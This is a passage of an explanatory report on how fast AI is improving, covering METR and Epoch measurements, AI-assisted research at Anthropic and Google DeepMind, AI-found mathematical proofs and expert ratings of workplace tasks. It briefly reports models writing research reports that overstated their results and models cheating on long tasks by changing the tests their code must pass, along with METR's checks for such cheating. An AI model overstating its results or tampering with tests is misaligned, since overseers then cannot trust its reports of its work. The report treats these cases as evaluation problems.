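- the time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index built from several mathematics tests;
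- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the results up to some date and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. It then added another data point and repeated the test. Curves that fit past results too closely tend to predict badly, so testing predictions guards against mistaking random ups and downs for an acceleration.

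On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact pace is uncertain. On WeirdML, one straight line gave the best predictions. WeirdML allows models only five tries and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on those conditions in reinforcement learning. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

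The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Epoch warns that other work may not have seen the same acceleration. The finding therefore supports the forecast less than the headline suggests. It is good evidence of faster progress in solving checkable problems, but little evidence of faster progress in making decisions whose quality becomes clear only months later.

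Larger training runs are a poor explanation for the change. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had not come mainly from larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to 25% over the year. Compute may still have mattered, because reasoning models brought more reinforcement learning and much longer answers at the same time, and both use compute. Epoch's test can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the better training methods that made them useful.

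The acceleration could also be temporary. A new technique can bring rapid gains while developers scale it up from almost nothing, then slower gains afterward. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of compute spending. The evidence from Anthropic in late 2026 suggests otherwise so far.

### What METR found at Anthropic

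METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on scores for unreleased models, internal data on compute, and interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's finding that scores had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Some accounts have mistaken those last two numbers,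 which express METR's judgment, for the statistical interval.

The estimate also depends on METR's method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

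The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up in Anthropic's AI development. METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research and guesses that the share is about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026.

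This explanation covers only the *extra* growth. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 19. If AI's help accounts for 80% of the additional 9 points, it contributes 7.2 points, or 38% of all current progress. The other 11.8 points come from everything else, including training compute that keeps growing at its old rate. The same 80% would be 23% of current progress if the speed-up is really 1.4-fold, and 51% if it is 2.8-fold. METR's finding is therefore compatible with compute remaining the largest single cause of progress.

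The evidence for AI's share of the acceleration is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true of everything they do, progress should have sped up far more than twofold. People may overrate their own gains, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

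Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line is as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because research also depends on compute for experiments.

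Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was making its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might be higher. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

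Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a road map.

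METR says its estimate of the pace may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable results, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The estimate may also be too low because some growth rates have risen further recently, or because AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

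### A different account from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own progress. Its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) describes the evidence, which included a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. People remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

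An internal index of 92 tests had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, 1.3 times the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, and the company credited more investment and computing power.

Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI with a larger role. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that AI's help in developing its successors was driving the recent leap in Google's models. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also attributed much of the improvement to investments and bets made six or seven months earlier, and denied that there had been any sudden change.

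The two statements don't necessarily conflict. The October report covered Argon, and Google has released stronger models since. AI can also be helping a great deal without measurably changing the overall pace yet. But the report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it describes a measured trend, while the interview gives an executive's explanation without supporting figures.

The gap between the two companies is also narrower than "twice as fast" and "no significant acceleration" suggest. Google's estimate of 1.3 matches the low figure that would not have surprised METR, and is close to the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models. Anthropic may use AI more effectively than Google, or the two internal indexes may measure different things. Most of the evidence is private, so there is no good way to tell.

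### Dividing progress between compute and methods

A simple calculation shows what a division would look like. Fivefold annual growth in training compute, combined with the threefold annual gain from better methods that Epoch AI assumed in its study of run lengths, gives a 15-fold annual increase in effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, each one's share is its part of the logarithm:

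log 5 ÷ log 15 ≈ 59% for compute, and log 3 ÷ log 15 ≈ 41% for methods

The result depends on how fast methods improved, which nobody knows well. Compute would explain 70% of recent progress if methods improved twofold a year, but 41% if they improved tenfold. The calculation also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer.

The share probably also differs between tasks. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, methods contributed much more in mathematics, where reinforcement learning has the clearest rewards, than in professional knowledge.

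The split is very different for the falling price of AI. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, while the compute each dollar of chips provides grows only about 1.49-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a factor of 8.7 for everything else, such as better training, smaller models, more efficient software for running them and perhaps thinner profit margins. On the logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for only about 16% of the fall.

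These two results apply to different stages of development. Developers first reach new abilities partly by using much more compute than anyone has used before, then find ways to provide the same abilities with far less. A smaller model may also have learned from text that a larger one wrote, in which case some of its apparent efficiency comes from compute the developer used earlier on the larger model.

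Executives at Google have long regarded compute and methods as complementary. When Kantrowitz (2025), in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, asked whether scale still mattered most, Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said that both scale and better methods were needed. Google co-founder Sergey Brin guessed that better methods would matter even more than more compute. He pointed to simulations of gravity, where better algorithms have brought larger gains than faster computers.

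Credit is hard to divide cleanly between compute and methods, partly because some methods work well only with enough compute. Suppose a larger training run alone would raise a score by 5 points, a new method alone would raise it by 2, and the two together raise it by 15. The remaining 8 points come from the combination. Compute accounts for 5 of the 15 points if we add it first and 13 if we add it second, so its share could be anywhere from 33% to 87%, even though we know every number exactly. Reinforcement learning on hard problems is one such method, because it achieves little until text prediction has produced a model that sometimes finds the right answer.

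Finding better methods also takes compute. A promising idea has to work in small experiments and then in larger ones before a developer uses it in a full training run, and most ideas fail. This is partly why final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If a lab doubles its experiments and finds a better method sooner, the resulting progress is usually attributed to the method, even though the lab might not have found it by then without the extra compute.

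AI's help with research makes it even harder to separate the effects of compute from those of algorithmic progress. An agent that writes code or runs an experiment uses inference compute to produce a better method. Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent based on Gemini, sped up a key component of Gemini by 23%, according to Xataka. That gain counts as algorithmic progress, but Google obtained it by running a model on many chips. Similarly, METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but the AI assistance that METR thinks explains most of it also runs on compute.

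The cleanest test would hold a leading developer's total compute fixed for several years, including the compute for experiments and AI assistants, and measure how much its models still improved. No leading developer has run this test, and export controls are the closest substitute. If Moonshot is right that losing the chips it rents abroad would double the time between its major models, better methods would still bring progress with less compute, but at about half the pace.

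## What benchmarks show about problem-solving

The third premise is that models' gains in capability include problem-solving, which means finding steps that nobody has supplied. No single benchmark can track this for long. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models tend to get so close to full marks within one to three years that a benchmark's scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. Researchers have therefore built measures that span easy and hard tests. Two of the best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

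### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. Its statistical model resembles those that examiners use when different students have answered different questions. Each AI model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score, as a share of full marks, is

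score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, so nobody has to decide which benchmarks are hard. A benchmark counts as difficult if able models do badly on it, and a model counts as able if it does well on difficult benchmarks. This method lets Epoch compare models with no benchmarks in common, provided each has results on at least four. The scale has no maximum and its units are arbitrary, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

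Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Models with abilities of 136, 150 and 164 should then score 20%, 50% and 80%. If the slope is 0.3, the same three models should score 1.5%, 50% and 98.5%. Steady growth in ability can therefore look like slow progress on one benchmark and a sudden breakthrough on another.

FrontierMath is one of the benchmarks on which scores rise steeply. On its hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The three models score 150, 159 and 162 on the ECI, so about 12 ECI points separate a score below 10% from one of 88%.

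Epoch AI has updated the trend lines behind its finding that reasoning models improve faster than non-reasoning models. The updated lines include only models that set a record when they came out. The ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gained 6 points a year, while the 13 reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, gained 14.

In Epoch's data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 with 161.6. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159 to 166, so the order of these three is uncertain. No model released in the following two months beat Claude Fable 5, while the trend line rose to 164.5. Epoch's 90% range for the next record at that point started at 161, so the pause is not evidence of a slowdown. Extended to mid-November 2026, the trend line reaches 168, with a range of 164 to 174.

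Stronger models have come out since September, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI keeps its own version of the index, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on that version since August 2025. The two versions may weight benchmarks differently, but OpenAI's shows no sign of a slowdown.

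A rising ECI doesn't by itself confirm the third premise. Like an IQ score, the index is based on the assumption of a single underlying ability, and some of its benchmarks test knowledge more than the ability to work out steps. A model's score would therefore also rise if it only knew more. Tests of long tasks are more informative, because few people could do hours of programming or research from memory.

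### How METR measures time horizons

Researchers at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR first times people on the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. They earned bonuses for speed or success, according to a review of the research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours.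 METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long.

Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve that relates success to length. It can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

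The tasks have to cover a huge range. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes 66 tasks in the original set that are single steps of software work and take people between 1 and 30 seconds. The set also included research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. This is problem-solving because the model has to find the later steps as it goes.

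| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

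The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but the pace has increased. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same.

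In November 2026, METR published results on a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The ECI points to a similar pace. When the index started, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. The two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely heavily on programming.

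### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the 228 tasks it was then using. Only 31 of those tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Understanding AI cautions against reading too much into Claude Opus 4.6's apparent leap ahead of the trend, because the interval for the model's result runs from 5 to 66 hours.

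A strong model solves most of the longest tasks, so METR has to extend the curve beyond the data to estimate the task length at which the model would fail half the time. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of tasks that take about 12 hours. With *b* at 0.6, roughly what Claude Opus 4.5's results imply, the curve gives a horizon of 24 hours. If the model solves three more of the 31 long tasks, its success rate rises to about 70% and its estimated horizon doubles to 49 hours.

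Sparse data also caused problems at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. In *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a commenter points out that some Claude models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of two to four, which should not happen if length alone determined difficulty.

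The label "16 hours" may also mislead. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post that criticizes METR's chart, argues that a 16-hour task is basically two eight-hour tasks joined together. METR's rule against tasks that people could split into independent parts partly addresses this objection, but two parts can depend on each other without the second being harder than the first.

These problems affect individual estimates more than the overall trend. The horizon grew about 200-fold in three years, from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours. Even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 40 times the high end of GPT-4's.

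### Whether errors compound at a constant rate

Many people doubt that AI can do long tasks because small errors add up. In the simplest version of this argument, a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon:

*P*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

We can use this rule to calculate how long a task can be at any level of reliability. The 80% horizon is 0.32 × *h* and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × *h*. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 80% on tasks of 3.9 hours, but 99% only on tasks of 10 minutes. If that were right, an employer who could tolerate only one failure in a hundred would have little use for the model, even though it could complete about half of the tasks that take a day and a half of work.

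METR also publishes 80% horizons, so we can test the rule. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives both figures for GPT-5. The table uses METR's first results for each model, from before it changed its tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under the rule | 80% horizon METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

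The rule was too optimistic both times, and more so for the newer model. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. The exact gap is uncertain because the first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours.

On long tasks the rule instead underestimates the chance of success. It gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 6% chance on a task four times as long as its horizon, but a curve fitted to the two figures in the table gives 31%. OpenAI's agents also did better than the rule predicts. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Under the rule, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so 46% should have fallen to 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, where the rule predicts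 a fall to 5%. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and they may have avoided long tasks that looked hopeless.

Both errors make sense if tasks differ more in how well they suit a model than in how many chances they give it to make a mistake. When METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

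Variation between tasks flattens the curve even if the rule holds within each one. Suppose a model's chance of success halves with every hour of task length on half of all tasks, and with every 16 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then three hours. Under the rule, its 80% horizon would be 58 minutes, but the true figure is 40 minutes because the tasks it is worse at cause failures even when they are short.

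For an employer, then, splitting work into short pieces may help less than learning which kinds of work the model can do. A second attempt also helps little on tasks the model always fails. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon well enough to say how far this pattern holds. METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If the scoring is wrong on one task in a hundred, even a perfect model gets only 99%.

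### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics avoid one weakness of benchmarks, because no answer existed for a model to see during training. In late 2026, AI solved several of these problems.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, except a simple, well-understood set, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach but described Claude as far ahead by the end. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

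On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. The same day, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistical patterns in number theory. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

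*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions on which researchers in theoretical computer science had built many other results. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The first assumption was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the power from 2 to 1.9992. The second assumption concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the power falls from 3 to 2.9995. Any such reduction was enough to refute the assumptions, but the practical gain is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, the lower power saves about 1% of the steps, before allowing for any overhead in the new method.

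These results are the best evidence for the third premise, because nobody gave the models the steps and experts had not found them in years of work. It is hard to argue that the models were only recalling what people had written, although a new proof can still combine known techniques, as most human proofs do.

In every case, people chose or approved the problem, and in some cases they also guided the approach, rewrote the argument or confirmed that it was right. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but someone has to make sure that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians originally asked. We also don't know how many other famous problems the companies tried without success. A benchmark such as FrontierMath is less impressive than the Riemann hypothesis, but its scores include the failures.

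### Open-ended research

Research often requires choosing the question and deciding what would count as a good answer. AI has done much worse at this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, although they already had information about it.

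Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers.

METR measured a similar gap in dollars using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, participants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR interviewed two leading participants and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's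 rate, $10,000 of human work would have cut it by about 4%. For budgets below about $3,300, the best model was better value than a person.

The usual explanation for such results, that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, is incomplete, because the speedrun has an exact score. But a 1% gain is easy to confuse with random variation between training runs, and METR found that the apparent gains of two older models were only such variation. Testing an idea for a training method properly therefore takes repeated experiments, whereas a program can check a proof in one run. The speedrun was also hard to improve because people had already found 78 improvements. So how easily and clearly a test can show that an idea has failed seems to matter, as well as whether the idea can be checked at all.

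Some research tasks have no automatic score. METR's November 2026 tests included asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which its staff judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because judging each attempt takes an expert's time.

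### Worn-out tests and cheating

A high score can come from an overused or faulty test. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, was no longer useful because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions. Developers can also tune their models to particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that companies that publish their models' parameters do this more than others.

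Epoch uses many benchmarks and keeps adding new ones, which makes it harder for one bad test to distort the ECI. It also runs some tests itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, so that it doesn't have to rely on the results developers choose to publish. Neither step helps if developers tune their models to most of the tests at once, but the new proofs show that at least some of the rise in mathematics scores is real.

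Long tasks create another opportunity to cheat. A model may make the scoring program report success without doing the work, for example by changing the tests its code is supposed to pass. METR searches for cheating with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review every suspicious attempt before METR finalizes the score. It has also removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to cheat on. Even so, if a model cheated undetected on three of the 31 longest tasks, its success rate on them would be about 10 percentage points too high, enough to double the estimated horizon in the earlier example.

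### Whether capability has a unit

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these measures can show how fast AI is improving. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, unlike a temperature scale, where each degree means the same amount of extra heat. Going from 0% to 5% on a test of making scientific breakthroughs would transform the world, while going from 90% to 95% would matter far less.

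ECI points may not represent equal amounts of ability across the scale, which is a serious problem for claims of acceleration. Reasoning models gain 14 points a year, while other models gained 6. If each point on the upper part of the scale represented less than 43% as much ability as a point lower down, the speed-up would disappear. Epoch says that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the assumptions of its statistical model, and no one can check it against a direct measurement of ability.

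The time horizon has a real unit, hours of human work, but Marcus objects in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Moravec's paradox supports him, and METR accepts part of the criticism. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence about horizons in accounting or law.

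The third premise requires only that models now solve problems that earlier models could not, and a ranking is enough to show that without a true unit. Forecasting when models will reach some level of ability does require a true unit, or at least a measure with a stable relation to that level.

### How far the tasks resemble real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to reveal much about AI's effect on jobs. He quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for judgment. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Witkin adds that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

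METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messy ones. In follow-up research, it found that performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. For example, METR's *Notes* describe a review of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, in which about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

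Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's figures to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's agents succeeded on slightly less than half of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on these tasks was about three hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's new tasks was about a working week, more than ten times as long. Naam also found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's trend implied.

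Part of the gap comes from how the two organizations count hours. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers already know their own code and can do in an hour or two what might take a newcomer a day. OpenAI also warns that researchers may give agents different tasks as the models improve. If those tasks are harder, the success rate will understate the progress. Neither point explains why the same agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

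## What tests on real work tasks show

The fourth premise is that capability on tests carries over to real work. A benchmark question usually has one right answer, but a memo to the sales team can be good or bad in many ways, and judging it takes someone who knows the job. Researchers have therefore asked people who do the work to judge AI's answers and to take part in experiments.

### Ratings by experienced workers

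The broadest test, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), comes from the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers that 41 language models gave to workplace assignments. They started with the tasks in O\*NET, the database that exposure studies use, and kept the 63% on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least a tenth of a worker's time. GPT-5 then turned each task into concrete assignments of about 150 words that included all the information needed to answer them. The results cover 12,078 assignments based on 6,648 tasks.

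The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and did not know that AI had written the answers. Each rater confirmed that an assignment was realistic, then scored five answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. A 7 meant that the answer met the minimum standard without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. Mertens and colleagues threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible times.

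Of all the answers, 60% were usable without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. These averages include small models and models from as early as 2023. The leading models of mid-2025 produced usable answers more than 70% of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

| Kind of work | Answers usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
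|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Law | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Among office support, management and law, AI did best on office support and worst on law. The forecast would suggest this order, since it puts clerical work before work that depends on judgment. But only 14 percentage points separate office support from law, and other occupations don't fit the order. AI did slightly better on healthcare work than on office support. It did no better on computing than on management, although it has made some of its fastest progress on benchmarks in programming.

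Management tasks also take longer than office tasks, and this difference would account for roughly half of the gap in success between them, based on how success varies with task length across the study. The figure for law is less certain than the others because it comes from only 600 ratings, or about 120 assignments.

A 60% success rate is also less useful than it may sound, because someone has to read every answer to find the 40% that need work. For a short letter, reading and correcting may take almost as long as writing. At an 80% success rate, the best models in the study could handle only tasks that take a person about five minutes.

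### Why longer tasks were only slightly harder

Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve that relates the success rate *P* to the number of minutes *T* that a person needs for the task:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ *T*)))

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Making a task ten times longer multiplies the odds of a usable answer by *e*^(−0.27), or 0.76. In METR's original data on software and research tasks, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 1.08 instead of 0.27, which multiplies the odds by 0.34 for the same increase in length. The last column of the table shows what METR's slope would imply if both curves had the same success rate at 10 minutes.

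| Length of task | Success on workplace tasks | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 68% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 42% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 55% | 20% |

If a model's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, a modest improvement can take the model from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at tasks of a certain length. Mertens and colleagues compare this to a crashing wave. If the success rate falls only gradually, an improvement raises it a little on tasks of every length, like a tide. Workers would have more warning of this gradual change, but they could not avoid it by moving to longer tasks.

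The difference in slope is too large for measurement alone to explain. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks lowers its slope only to 0.99. The raters' rough estimates of how long a task takes could flatten the curve through random error, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Most individual models also have flat curves, so the pattern does not come from mixing strong and weak ones. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may matter more, because finding a subtle bug has a definite right answer, unlike most office work.

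Raters may also miss mistakes. An automated software test will catch one faulty line, but a manager reading a market analysis may accept a plausible but wrong figure. If longer tasks leave more room for such errors, success falls faster with task length than the ratings show.

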